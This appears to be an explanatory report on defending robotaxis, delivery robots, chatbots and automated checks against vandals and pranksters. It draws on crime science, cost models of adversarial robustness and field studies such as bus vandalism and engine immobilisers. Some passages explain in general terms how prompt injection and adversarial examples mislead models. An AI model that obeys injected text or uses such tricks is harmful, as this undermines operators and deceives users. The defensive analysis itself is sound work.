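# Defending deployed AI systems against vandals, pranksters and petty criminals

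## Casual attackers, AI in public use, and the basic ideas of crime science

A deployed AI system is an AI product that members of the public use or meet in daily life. Examples include robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves), delivery robots on pavements, chatbots on shop websites, and automated checks such as software that estimates a customer's age from a photograph. The companies that run these systems have to protect them from people who damage, obstruct or trick them. Crime science, the study of how to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens, offers ideas for doing this. Criminologists developed these ideas by studying shoplifting, burglary and vandalised phone booths, well before driverless cars carried passengers.

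### Casual and skilled attackers

A casual attacker is a vandal, prankster or petty criminal who uses cheap, obvious means and neither has nor needs technical knowledge of the system. Each attempt takes very little money or time, perhaps an egg and a minute. Attempts are frequent, either because one person keeps at it or because many people have the same idea. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man has egged the company's cars at least 30 times since September 2026, though they are unsure whether they can charge him.

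A skilled attacker studies a system and builds an attack for it. Most of the effort and expense comes before the first attempt, in study, equipment and trials, and few people can manage it. The possible gain is larger, however, than from a casual attack such as throwing an egg, which affects only the car it hits. Cars in one fleet usually run the same software, so a flaw in one may exist in all of them. Motive does not distinguish skilled attackers from casual ones, since a prankster can be highly skilled and a thief can be entirely casual.

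The term "casual attacker" also does not describe a fixed type of person. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, argues that everyone has some probability of committing a crime, depending on circumstances, and draws no hard line between criminals and other people. This view fits casual attacks on AI systems well, since someone who taunts a chatbot out of boredom may never break a law.

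Criminologists who write about AI usually sort offences by the role AI plays. Hayward and Maas (2026), in *Inteligência Artificial e Crime*, a Portuguese translation of their 2021 article, distinguish crimes with AI, crimes by AI and crimes against AI. In a crime with AI, the system is a tool. In 2019, for example, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and talked a manager at an energy company into transferring $243,000. In a crime by AI, the system is an intermediary, as when a shopping program made by artists bought illegal drugs on the dark web. Vandalism and pranks against deployed systems belong in the third category, crimes against AI, in which the system is the target.

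Physical attacks fit these categories a little awkwardly. Hayward and Maas have deception and corruption in mind, such as false training data or misleading inputs, and Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, summarises the class in the same way. Throwing an egg at a car does not deceive its AI system. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, comes closer with crimes "against the machine", which cover offences against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, systems and networks. A robotaxi sent back to the depot for cleaning is unavailable, but Maras equates the class with crime that depends on computers, and egg-throwing does not. Including physical damage therefore extends the published categories.

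Some of these acts may not legally be crimes, but this matters less for prevention than one might expect. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) advise analysts not to define an offence in legal terms, because offenders seldom think in those terms when deciding what to do.

### What a passer-by or a user can reach

A robotaxi typically carries cameras, radar and lidar. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, and lidar does much the same with laser pulses, which gives precise distances. Software combines the readings, labels the things around the car (a cyclist, a kerb, a parked van), predicts how they will move and plans a path. A passer-by can reach the bodywork and, because the sensors have to face the street, can also touch their outer surfaces and alter the scene in front of them. A passenger can reach the cabin. Both can affect the software only through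 what the sensors detect.

A delivery robot works on similar principles but is smaller. It is usually a wheeled box with a locked compartment, which moves at about walking pace and detects obstacles with cameras and short-range distance sensors. Often a remote worker can take over when the software cannot handle a situation. The robot travels on the pavement, where anyone walking past can touch it, block it or kick it.

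A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and any documents the software fetches as one stream of text, with markers to show which part came from whom. Training teaches the model to give the operator's part more weight, but no physical barrier separates the parts. A user can add text to the stream by typing, and so can the writer of a web page if the chatbot later fetches that page.

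An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. It receives the picture as numbers, one set for each pixel. As Hayward and Maas explain, these numbers pass through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit sends a signal onward only if enough units in the previous layer have signalled. During training, the system strengthens or weakens the connections between units after each right or wrong answer. Groups of units come to respond to colours, then edges and corners, then shapes such as eyes, and finally whole concepts such as "dog". Robotaxis and many automated checks use classifiers, and anyone who supplies the picture or stands in front of the camera controls part of the input.

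Hayward and Maas add that such systems often depend heavily on details that people would not think important, and that skilled attackers exploit this. An adversarial example is an input altered by calculation so that a model produces a wrong output. The change may be too slight for a person to notice. A physical adversarial example is a real object, such as a printed sticker, that has this effect through the model's camera. It has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on one model and tries it on another whose workings are unknown.

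Prompt injection is the corresponding problem for language models. Someone places text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Making an adversarial example requires a model to compute on and some idea of how to use it, but a casual attacker can attempt prompt injection with ordinary words and no calculation. Skilled attackers can prepare far more elaborate text.

### Offenders, targets and guardians

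Clarke complains that criminologists have long confused explaining crime with explaining the criminal. A person's upbringing or temperament may make an offence more likely, but the offence also needs an opportunity. Two theories of opportunity underlie most of crime science.

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed the first, routine activity theory, in 1979. They wanted to explain changes in American crime rates between 1947 and 1974, according to *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019). They argued that a predatory crime happens when a likely offender and a suitable target come together in time and place and no capable guardian is present. Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given, so their theory implies that crime can rise even if no more people are inclined to commit it, as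 long as there are more targets or fewer guardians. Felson and Clarke attribute the burglary wave of the 1960s and 1970s to more homes standing empty by day, as more women took full-time jobs, and to household electronics becoming easier to carry. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

The word "target" covers objects as well as people, since the owner is often somewhere else. Felson and Clarke list four things that make a target attractive, all from the offender's point of view: value, inertia (how hard the thing is to move), visibility and access. They were thinking mainly of theft, and the list needs some adjustment for vandalism. A robotaxi's weight protects it from a thief on foot but not from someone who only wants to dirty it. Its value to a prankster may be a laugh or a video clip. Visibility and access apply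 without change, because a robotaxi has to be out on the street to earn money. The supply of such targets is also growing quickly. Stumpf puts Waymo's total at more than 270 million driverless miles, with another 4 million each week.

A robotaxi has no driver to guard it. Felson and Clarke stress that guardians are rarely police officers. A neighbour, a doorman or a co-worker discourages crime simply by being around, often without meaning to. A human taxi driver protects the taxi in the same way while doing another job, and automation removes that protection as a side effect. Whether cameras on the car replace it depends partly on how a guardian is defined. Felson and Clarke describe guardians as people. *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (Clarke and Eck, 2016), a police manual with several chapters reprinted in McKee's *Section 4.1*, also counts security devices. On that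 broader view, a capable guardian is any person or device whose presence makes an offence less likely. The practical question is then whether a camera with nobody visibly behind it deters anyone.

Clarke and Eck name two other people who can prevent an offence. A handler, such as a parent or friend, has some influence over the offender. A manager is responsible for the place, as a landlord is for a bar. A chatbot's user usually has no handler or bystander nearby, so nearly all of the control falls to the company that manages the site.

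The second theory, the rational choice view of offending, concerns the offender's decision. Felson and Clarke treat offending as something people do to gain a benefit, even if they weigh only a few benefits and risks, and do so hastily. Offenders think mostly about what is immediate, so the chance that somebody will step in on the spot matters more to them than a court case months away.

The theory can apply even to a person throwing eggs. Clarke and Eck concede, in the chapters that McKee reprints, that its name is misleading, since it requires neither careful planning nor success. They also doubt that "senseless" vandalism lacks a purpose, because people can use graffiti to mark a gang's territory, tell buyers where to find drugs, or show off. Ife and colleagues are more cautious. They note that stress and prompting cues can set off a bar fight that nobody intended, and that some online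 offences begin with as little intent, as when a user stumbles on a fault in a website and is tempted to see where it leads. For casual attackers, it is safer to assume the weaker version of the theory, which is that they respond to their immediate situation whether or not they have thought about it.

### Five ways to change a situation

Situational crime prevention applies both theories. Clarke defines it as a set of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. The measures must target a highly specific form of crime, change the immediate setting in as systematic and lasting a way as possible, and make the crime seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders.

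In 1998 Felson and Clarke listed 16 techniques in four groups: effort, risk, reward and excuses. Derek Cornish and Clarke expanded the list in 2003 to 25 techniques in five groups, according to the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022). The new group, provocations, made room for unplanned offences. The everyday examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a one-page grid from an American publisher of police guides. The online examples come from Ife and colleagues.

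| Group | What changes for the offender | Everyday example | Online example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | The act becomes harder | Steering column locks | Automatic software updates |
| Increase the risks | Someone is more likely to notice or identify the offender | Red light cameras | Identity checks for money transfers |
| Reduce the rewards | The act brings in less | Removable car radios | Backups, which free victims from paying to recover their files |
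| Reduce provocations | Fewer things irritate or prompt the offender | Efficient queues and polite service | Quick removal of abusive posts |
| Remove excuses | The rule becomes hard to overlook | "No Parking" signs | Rules that a website displays and enforces |

The groups overlap. The grid lists graffiti cleaning under rewards, because it denies the graffiti writer an audience, but lists rapid repair of vandalism under provocations, because visible damage encourages others to copy it. The 1998 list put rapid repair under rewards. A company that promptly washes graffiti off its robotaxi both denies the writer an audience and discourages imitation.

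Target hardening means making a thing physically or technically harder to damage, steal or misuse. It is one of the 25 techniques and belongs to the effort group. Engineers harden a target when they train a classifier to resist adversarial examples or fit a stronger lid to a delivery robot. The other 24 techniques change who is watching, what the offender gains or what provokes him, rather than the machine's own resistance.

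Clarke's insistence on specific crimes also matters in practice. He cites research in a British city where burglars who wanted cash and jewellery mostly worked on foot in older districts near the centre, while those who wanted televisions drove to newer suburbs. The researchers recommended different measures for each. Similarly, breaking into a delivery robot for the food and tipping it over for fun may need different remedies, even if an operator logs both as vandalism.

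### Displacement, diffusion of benefits and adaptation

The usual objection to this approach is that a blocked offender will simply go elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, and Felson and Clarke distinguish five forms. Suppose a company posts guards where its robotaxis wait for passengers. Vandals might move to another street (geographical displacement), come back after the guards have left (temporal), pick on another company's cars (target), find another way to do damage (tactical) or take up a different offence, such as shoplifting (crime type). Ife and colleagues add a change of perpetrator, in which someone new replaces the person who was deterred.

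Clarke, looking back on the early study *Crime as Opportunity*, explains that displacement is a test of the whole approach, not only of a single measure. If opportunity is a cause of crime, removing opportunities should reduce crime without displacing it. If opportunity only determines when and where a crime takes place, the crime should reappear at another time or place.

Rational choice theory supports a middle position, that offenders will move when the benefits of moving outweigh the drawbacks. Felson and Clarke argue that a casual shoplifter who meets new security in one supermarket will not switch to another unless it is equally convenient, and is most unlikely to start snatching bags. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, a chapter of Clarke and Eck's manual, advises looking for the easiest change an offender could make, because displaced crime will probably turn up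 there. Reviewers of field studies have generally found displacement to be partial or absent. But some displacement escapes detection, according to another guide from the Center, for instance when offenders move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data. A robotaxi company that counts only attacks on its own cars would likewise miss attacks displaced to other targets.

Offenders may find it much easier to move to a new target online than on the street. Ife and colleagues describe relocation as effectively free for cybercriminals, who can change an address and carry on. A prankster frustrated by one chatbot can open another in seconds. Findings about displacement from car parks and housing estates may therefore apply to robotaxis but not to chatbots.

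Diffusion of benefits is the opposite effect, in which crime also falls outside the places or targets that a measure protects. Felson and Clarke report that after red light cameras went up at certain junctions in Strathclyde, fewer drivers ran the lights at other junctions nearby as well. They attribute this to offenders hearing of a new measure without knowing how far it extends, and so overestimating its reach.

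Adaptation takes longer. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 11* describes it as offenders, as a population, discovering new weaknesses after a measure has been in place for some time. Those who adapt need not be the people the measure first stopped. British card fraud fell after police, government and card issuers tightened procedures in the mid-1990s, then rose again as internet sales grew and gangs took up counterfeiting. By contrast, better safes made safecracking rare, and it has stayed rare. Ife and colleagues use "adaptation" more narrowly, for offenders who learn of a measure and change their methods to commit the same crime. Felson and Clarke would call this tactical displacement. *Step 11* also mentions defiance, in which people who consider a measure illegitimate offend more because of it, but there is little evidence for this.

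Adaptation can also make a skilled attacker's work available to casual attackers. Hayward and Maas give the example of Blackshades, a non-AI program that sold for $40 through PayPal and let buyers with no technical skill spy on other people's computers and hold their files to ransom. Sales stopped only after an international police operation. Hayward and Maas expect criminals to want similar AI tools, and they note that AI researchers publish openly and can often reproduce one another's methods within months. They add that methods that are easy to use in a laboratory may be hard to repeat outside it.

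## Models of cost: when frequent small attacks justify a stronger defence

A company can train a classifier to resist adversarial examples, but the resulting "robust" model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) attributes this to the loss of many weak correlations that ordinary training picks up. These correlations help on average, but an attacker can exploit them. Whether the robust model is worth using depends on how often people attack and how much each error costs.

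### The break-even point

Raff and colleagues describe the choice between a normal and a robust model with three quantities. A is the normal model's accuracy, p is the share of all inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust, so the robust model's accuracy is A − z. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and that the robust model misreads attacked inputs only as often as ordinary ones.

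Suppose that all errors cost the same. The normal model misreads a fraction 1 − A of the ordinary inputs and all of the attacked ones, so its overall error rate is:

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + Ap

The robust model has the same error rate on everything:

1 − A + z

The two are equal when z = A·p. Robustness pays if it costs less accuracy than this, and otherwise it does not.

In the case that Raff and colleagues work through, the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. To do as well overall, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, which is 0.95 percentage points lower. Out of 10,000 inputs, 9,900 are ordinary, and the normal model gets 495 of them wrong. It also gets all 100 attacked inputs wrong, which makes 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595 errors.

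Adversarial and ordinary errors often differ in cost. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that software approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay voluntarily or under legal pressure, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If an adversarial error costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the robust model saves r·p·(A − z) on attacked inputs and loses (1 − p)·z on ordinary inputs. Setting these equal gives z = rpA / (1 − p + rp). The table shows the lowest acceptable accuracy for a robust model when the normal model is 95% accurate.

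| Share of inputs that are attacks | Adversarial error costs the same | Costs 10 times as much | Costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.91% | 94.06% | 86.36% |
| 1% | 94.05% | 86.28% | 47.26% |
| 10% | 85.50% | 45.00% | 7.84% |

Rarer attacks can justify the same defence if they cost more. Attacks on one input in a thousand that cost ten times as much as ordinary errors justify almost the same loss of accuracy as attacks on one in a hundred that cost the same as ordinary errors. In the bottom right corner, following the formula would mean choosing a model that is nearly always wrong, because the formula compares only two models. A company in that position should stop relying on the automated decision. A prank may also do less harm than an ordinary mistake. If such pranks cost a tenth as much and make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be 94.90% accurate to be worth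 using.

Raff and colleagues also write that robustness helps most when the standard model is least accurate, but their own formula implies the opposite. The acceptable loss, A·p, grows with A, because a robust model that is more accurate in general also gets more of the attacked inputs right.

Training adds a further cost. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training a normal one, and a company that retrains every quarter bears that cost four times a year. With equal error costs, the robust model avoids Ap − z errors per input, and the extra training cost is spread over all the errors avoided. Suppose that normal training costs $1,000 and robust training costs $100,000, that 1% of inputs are attacks, and that the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy. Over 10 million inputs it avoids 45,000 errors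 at $2.20 each, but over 100,000 inputs it avoids only 450, at $220 each. If z is greater than Ap, the robust model makes more errors than the normal one, so the extra cost isn't justified however expensive each error is.

### When the assumptions fail

Attacks on a normal model often fail. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation under realistic conditions, in which attackers knew only part of how the system worked and succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, the normal model in the worked case makes 528 errors rather than 595, and the robust model must be 94.72% accurate to match it. The accuracy that the robust model can lose before it does worse than the normal model falls from 0.95 percentage points to 0.28.

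The assumption about the robust model is just as generous. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, report that later researchers found that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had claimed. If attackers beat the robust model half the time and the normal model every time, the robust model must be at least 94.49% accurate on ordinary inputs to be worth using. If they beat both models equally often, the robust model is not worth any loss of accuracy.

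That last case matters for casual attackers because most defences that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed protect against small alterations to an image, and someone with no technical knowledge has no reason to keep alterations small. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for recognising handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break under the usual rules. With large, obvious changes that left the digit readable, the model failed every time. Another crude method, which used no information about the model's workings, needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

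A casual attacker can also present ordinary inputs until the model misreads one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If a robust model is less accurate on ordinary inputs, it inconveniences honest users and is also more exposed to this attack. A model that is 95% accurate misreads about one input in 20, and one that is 94.05% accurate misreads about one in 17.

Gilmer and colleagues also reproduce a comparison of three image classifiers, one undefended and two defended, whose measured performance gives a break-even point. A company would prefer the first defended model to the undefended one only if it believed that attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the method tested. The second defended model was not the best choice at any attack frequency, although it was more accurate on ordinary images than the first and more robust than the undefended model.

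### How frequent is frequent?

An operator may feel under constant attack even when p is tiny. Suppose a robotaxi's classifier reads ten images a second for ten hours a day, or 360,000 images. If somebody interferes with the car's view for one minute every day, attacks make up 600 of those images, or 0.17%. By the equal-cost formula, the company could give up only 0.16 percentage points of accuracy for a stronger defence. By contrast, an automated age check may receive only one picture from each customer, so if one customer in ten tries to cheat, p is 10%.

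The formula also suits the age check better because the cost of a car's error is hard to assign to one prediction. A car reads the same scene many times, and a single misread image may have no effect while a run of them causes an accident. The calculation excludes damage to the bodywork, since no classifier, however robust, prevents an egg from landing on a car. Cleaning costs, as in Denver, should be counted separately.

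To use the formula, a company also needs an estimate of p. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully check a random sample of predictions, which puts a probable upper limit on p. For instance, if 300 random inputs include no attacks, p is below 1% with about 95% confidence, provided the checkers can recognise an attack. They also suggest restricting who can use a system, for example by requiring a payment card at sign-up, which criminologists would call situational crime prevention. Such restrictions lower p, and if p halves, the loss of accuracy worth accepting for robustness halves too.

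Attackers may also respond to the defence, so p may depend on the defence as well as the neighbourhood. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) model this as a game in which both sides have costs and two strategies to choose from. They conclude that the most influential factor in practice might be the maximum amount of adversarial examples. This conclusion is rightly tentative, but it agrees with the simpler formula that a company needs to know how many attacks to expect before choosing a defence.

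### Why most weak targets escape

The number of attacks depends partly on whether attacking is profitable. Florêncio and Herley (2013) note in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most internet users choose poor passwords, reuse them and ignore warnings, yet according to estimates, fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a given year. If a person's security were only as good as its weakest point, we would expect far more people to be harmed.

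Florêncio and Herley argue that a criminal who attacks a crowd needs an overall profit. His expected gain from each person is the chance that the person succumbs multiplied by the amount he would gain, discounted for the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud. His expected profit is the sum of these gains minus the cost of the whole campaign. One easy victim does not help him much if he cannot tell who it is.

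Suppose that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as their password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all reach the same account and have to share the money. Their average return is 100 million times smaller than an attacker would expect if he assumed that he could get into every account and keep all the money.

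*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as a mass phishing email. In a non-scalable attack, each target takes effort, so the cost rises in proportion to their number. Any attack that requires physical proximity is non-scalable, since getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one.

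A non-scalable attacker therefore has to choose his targets well, which Herley shows is hard when good ones are rare. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, he must find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among the rest. In his 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley adds that effort spent on individuals is profitable only if they are worth more than average, and few people are when value is concentrated. Fewer than 2% of Americans, for example, have above-average wealth.

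This protects weak targets without making them stronger, so the protection can disappear quickly. Suppose an attack on a million accounts costs $1,000 and yields $100 from each account it breaches. If only one account is vulnerable, the attacker would lose $900, so its owner is safe because everybody else is careful. If eleven are vulnerable, the attacker would make $100, and all eleven owners would lose their money. A cheaper campaign or a new way of turning access into cash would have the same effect.

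Florêncio and Herley conclude that the diversity of defences matters more than their strength, since people can all be careless as long as they are careless in different ways. A fleet of robotaxis that share software has little of this protection, so the average return on an attack can jump from almost nothing to a great deal.

### Rewards other than money

Florêncio and Herley deliberately leave vandals and pranksters out of their theory, which assumes that attackers want only money, not revenge, fame or to satisfy their curiosity. They mention that a vandal may gain far less than the victim loses, but don't analyse it further. Herley likewise limits his argument to financial crime and leaves open which targets are most at risk from other kinds of crime.

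Some of the reasoning does carry over. Rational choice theory suggests that a vandal is unlikely to cross a city just to kick a delivery robot. Physical vandalism also doesn't scale, because one person can attack only a limited number of targets in an evening.

The theory's reasons why weak targets escape attack mostly do not apply to vandals. A vandal does not need to attack many targets, so a low average return across a million of them does not matter to him. He does not have to search for good targets, because robotaxis are easy to recognise and any one will do. He also does not have to turn access into money, which Herley considers the hardest part of much cybercrime. Herley notes that a few screenshots or a defaced web page are enough in many non-financial attacks online.

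Competition also affects pranksters differently from thieves. Thieves who break into the same bank account have to divide its contents, but many people can laugh at the same chatbot blunder. Publicity can even increase the reward for the next prankster, though repetition may eventually make the joke stale. A wording that works on one chatbot also takes almost no effort to copy. Pranks on chatbots may therefore scale in a way that physical attacks on robots do not, because a large number of physical attacks requires many people or one very persistent person.

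The lack of profit in an attack is poor evidence that nobody will try it. The attacker's gain is also a poor guide to the damage, since a prank that amuses someone for a minute may put a vehicle out of service for hours. The theory does help explain why attacks become more common. Attacks that are rare because they are dull or awkward may become common as soon as somebody makes them funny or easy.

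### Cheaper acts with the same effect

Even a determined attacker does not need the most ingenious method. Florêncio and Herley describe an elegant attack on European chip-and-PIN cards that let a thief use one without knowing its PIN. They see little reason for criminals to bother with it, because European shops also accepted American cards that lacked this protection.

Gilmer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to adversarial examples. Papers on the subject often describe an attacker who makes a self-driving car misread a stop sign by altering it too subtly for people to notice. This takes expertise and effort, and it may not work on the car's actual system. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works at any distance and in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues conclude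 that designers need control systems that stay safe when sign detection fails, and they doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny alterations but reads ordinary signs less well.

They find the same weakness in other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines gains little from a number plate that confuses only the software, because a person may review the photograph. An intruder who has to get past both a face recognition camera and a human guard would prefer a disguise that fools both. Raff and colleagues add that someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the written record.

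Gilmer and colleagues also describe how members of the public fooled a popular phone app that labelled photographs as "hot dog" or "not hot dog". People used everyday objects and a dachshund in a costume, apparently without any special expertise, and posted the app's mistakes on Twitter. The app was a toy and its users were playing, so the example is a fair picture of casual attackers but weak evidence about serious crime.

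The argument depends on the easier act having the same effect, and vandals often want effects that do not involve the classifier. Somebody who wants to stop a delivery robot can stand in front of it, and a stronger classifier would not prevent that. Defenders who follow criminologists' advice to look for the easiest change an offender could make would quickly find this option.

### When a subtle attack is worth the trouble

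Some attackers do need to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may keep working for longer before anyone finds it. They describe a group of banned people who want to get past both cameras and guards. The guards do not know their faces but watch for odd behaviour, so a disguise has to look natural. Another attacker might hide a command to a voice assistant in a recording that the owner will also hear. Even in these cases, the attack only has to avoid suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product where an attacker would need a change that people could not detect at all, and found no convincing example. Their search dates from 2018, and they described it as a first step.

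Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with his colleagues' suggestion that a model with more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. He argues that the number of possible mistakes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them on many different models. He also considers it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are.

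The best reason to take designed attacks seriously is that repeated use can make up for the work of developing them. Suppose a designed attack takes effort F to develop and a for each use, while a crude act takes b for each use, with the risk of punishment counted as effort in a and b. The designed attack takes less effort overall only after F / (b − a) uses. If development takes 200 hours and each use saves one minute, that is 12,000 uses. If a is no lower than b, the designed attack always takes more effort overall.

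On the street, somebody still has to put an object in the right place, so a designed attack may save little or nothing per use. Its advantage would have to be a lower risk of being caught or an effect that no crude act can produce. Online, a file can be copied at almost no cost, and the person who uses it need not have developed it. The cheaper-substitute argument is therefore stronger for robotaxis and delivery robots than for automated checks that accept uploaded pictures.

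Many casual attackers would not want a subtle attack even if it took no extra effort. A vandal who is showing off needs an audience, and a protester usually wants people to know what the protest is about. A teenager trying to pass an age check does want to escape notice, but how subtle the trick must be depends on the setting. Staff at a shop counter may stop an obvious trick even if the software accepts it. At home nobody else is watching, so the teenager can use any crude method that the software accepts.

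## Field evaluations of measures against vandalism and petty theft

Bus companies, railways and car makers dealt with casual attackers long before robotaxi companies did, and researchers have measured how well some of their countermeasures worked. The better studies compare targets that have the measure with similar targets that don't, because crime also rises and falls for unrelated reasons. Such studies are more common for theft than for vandalism. When Barker and Bridgeman (1994) wrote guidance on preventing vandalism, they found fewer well-evaluated schemes than they had expected, so they relied partly on four case studies.

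Vandalism is also hard to count. Clarke (1978), in *Tackling Vandalism*, a collection of British Home Office studies, notes that most incidents are trivial on their own and serious only in total. Victims report few of them to the police, so researchers who want reliable figures have to inspect the damage themselves.

### Supervision on double-deck buses

For the Home Office's *Crime as Opportunity* (1976), a researcher spent five evenings in two Manchester garages recording damage to a random sample of 99 double-deck buses. Each hole, tear or piece of writing on or around a seat scored one to three points, depending on its size. The analysis left out scratches, which bags and umbrellas might have caused. Some buses had only a driver, while others also had a conductor, who spent most of the journey downstairs. The table shows the average damage score per seat.

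| Deck | Driver only | Conductor on about 80% of journeys | Conductor, front entrance | Conductor, rear entrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Upper | 5.12 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 1.97 |

Driver-only buses had almost twice as much damage on their upper decks as any other type of bus, although they were the newest. This is because a vandal upstairs is less likely to be seen. On every type of bus, the worst damage was at the back seat, which other passengers could not easily watch. Buses with stairs at the rear, where somebody might come up at any moment, had the least damage upstairs.

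The study compared different buses at one time, not the same buses before and after they lost their conductors. The driver-only buses might therefore have carried rowdier passengers, though the researchers saw no reason to think so. On 47 journeys where they recorded seating, about 21% of upper-deck passengers were under 16, against 14% downstairs. That gap is small compared with the twentyfold difference in damage, but people who want to cause damage may choose seats where nobody can see them. The study is good evidence of where vandals strike, but weaker evidence of how much damage a conductor would prevent.

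The bus company estimated that vandalism cost it about £150,000 a year. The researchers suspected that driver-only buses might save money only if the company left most of the damage unrepaired or fitted tougher seats. A robotaxi company similarly has to weigh the driver's wages it saves against the cost of vandalism.

### Steering column locks and a helmet law

A steering column lock works by increasing the effort needed to drive a car away without its key. British manufacturers fitted one to nearly every new car from January 1971. The Home Office researchers compared 917 cars stolen in London in 1969 with 918 stolen in 1973. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of the first sample and 5.1% of the second, even though their share of all cars on the road had risen slightly. New motorcycles and commercial vehicles, which were not required to have the lock, served as a comparison group. Their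 share of thefts rose from 19% to 22.5%.

The researchers estimated that a new car's risk of theft fell by about two-thirds, while an old car's risk nearly doubled. They thought some thieves had most likely switched to older cars. Total vehicle theft in London did not fall, and by 1974 it was about 80% higher than in 1970. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a later textbook chapter, cites the two samples as evidence of no overall change, but the samples were the same size by design, so they cannot show whether total theft changed.

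West Germany required locks on all cars, old and new. Car theft was 62% lower in 1963, the first full year in which every car had a lock, than in 1960, the last full year in which none did. The risk to each car was almost the same in 1972 as in 1963, although the number of registered cars had grown by 86%. There was no comparison group, but a large, sudden fall that lasts nine years is unlikely to be a coincidence. British researchers concluded that protecting only some of a country's cars achieves little while equally attractive unprotected ones are nearby.

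From June 1973 British motorcyclists had to wear helmets, which unintentionally made a thief without one conspicuous. Thefts of motorcycles and similar vehicles in London fell by 24% over the next twelve months, from 5,280 to 3,997, while thefts of other motor vehicles rose by 35%. Some thieves may have switched to cars. But a determined thief could have brought a helmet, so the fall suggests that many thefts were casual enough for a small extra risk to prevent them.

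### The Dutch study of engine immobilisers

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that prevents a car from starting without its key. The European Union made it compulsory in all new cars from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this law as a natural experiment, meaning a change outside the researchers' control that gives a measure to some targets but not to similar ones. Under the law, whether a car had an immobiliser depended on its year of manufacture. If owners had chosen instead, those most worried about theft might have bought the device, and a simple comparison would have confused its effect with their higher risk.

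Van Ours and Vollaard studied the effect of electronic engine immobilisers on thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, controlling for car age, model and calendar year. The device reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%. The risk for older cars without it rose by about 26%, though this estimate is imprecise. They subtract the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46%, and describe the overall effect as about 50%.

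This subtraction is rough because the two percentages apply to different cars. If both are right, and old and new cars would otherwise have been equally attractive to thieves, total thefts would fall by 23% with half of all cars fitted and by 62% with nine in ten fitted. The finding that the device protects individual cars is therefore firmer than the national total. *Engine Immobilizers (Australia)*, from the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, also supports that finding and rates the device "Effective".

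The device became less effective about ten years after it appeared, when thieves found an electronic way around it. The workaround took considerable preparation and technical knowledge, so the device still hindered occasional offenders. A measure can therefore keep stopping casual attackers after skilled ones have learned to defeat it.

The evidence for household security measures is weaker than their popularity might suggest. As of 2013, Van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that burglar alarms reduce burglary independently of other precautions. Alarms may still work, but their effect is hard to measure because households choose whether to install them, and those that do may differ in other ways from those that don't. The immobiliser law avoided this problem.

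### Cleaning New York's subway trains

By 1984 graffiti covered every car of the New York subway. *Subway Graffiti in New York City* (Sloan-Howitt and Kelling, 1990) describes several remedies that failed. Young people cut through the fences around train yards, and special paints did not resist graffiti. Offenders whom the city made to clean trains used what they learned to produce graffiti that was harder to remove.

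*For the MTA, a graffiti-free 25 years* (Second Avenue Sagas, 2014) reports that guard dogs and a double set of ten-foot fences protected a subway yard in Queens from graffiti in 1981 until vandals changed tactics. Sloan-Howitt and Kelling write instead that media pressure made the transit authority abandon a plan for attack dogs, but they agree that fences failed. In 1983 the authority painted hundreds of subway cars white, which only gave the vandals a fresh surface.

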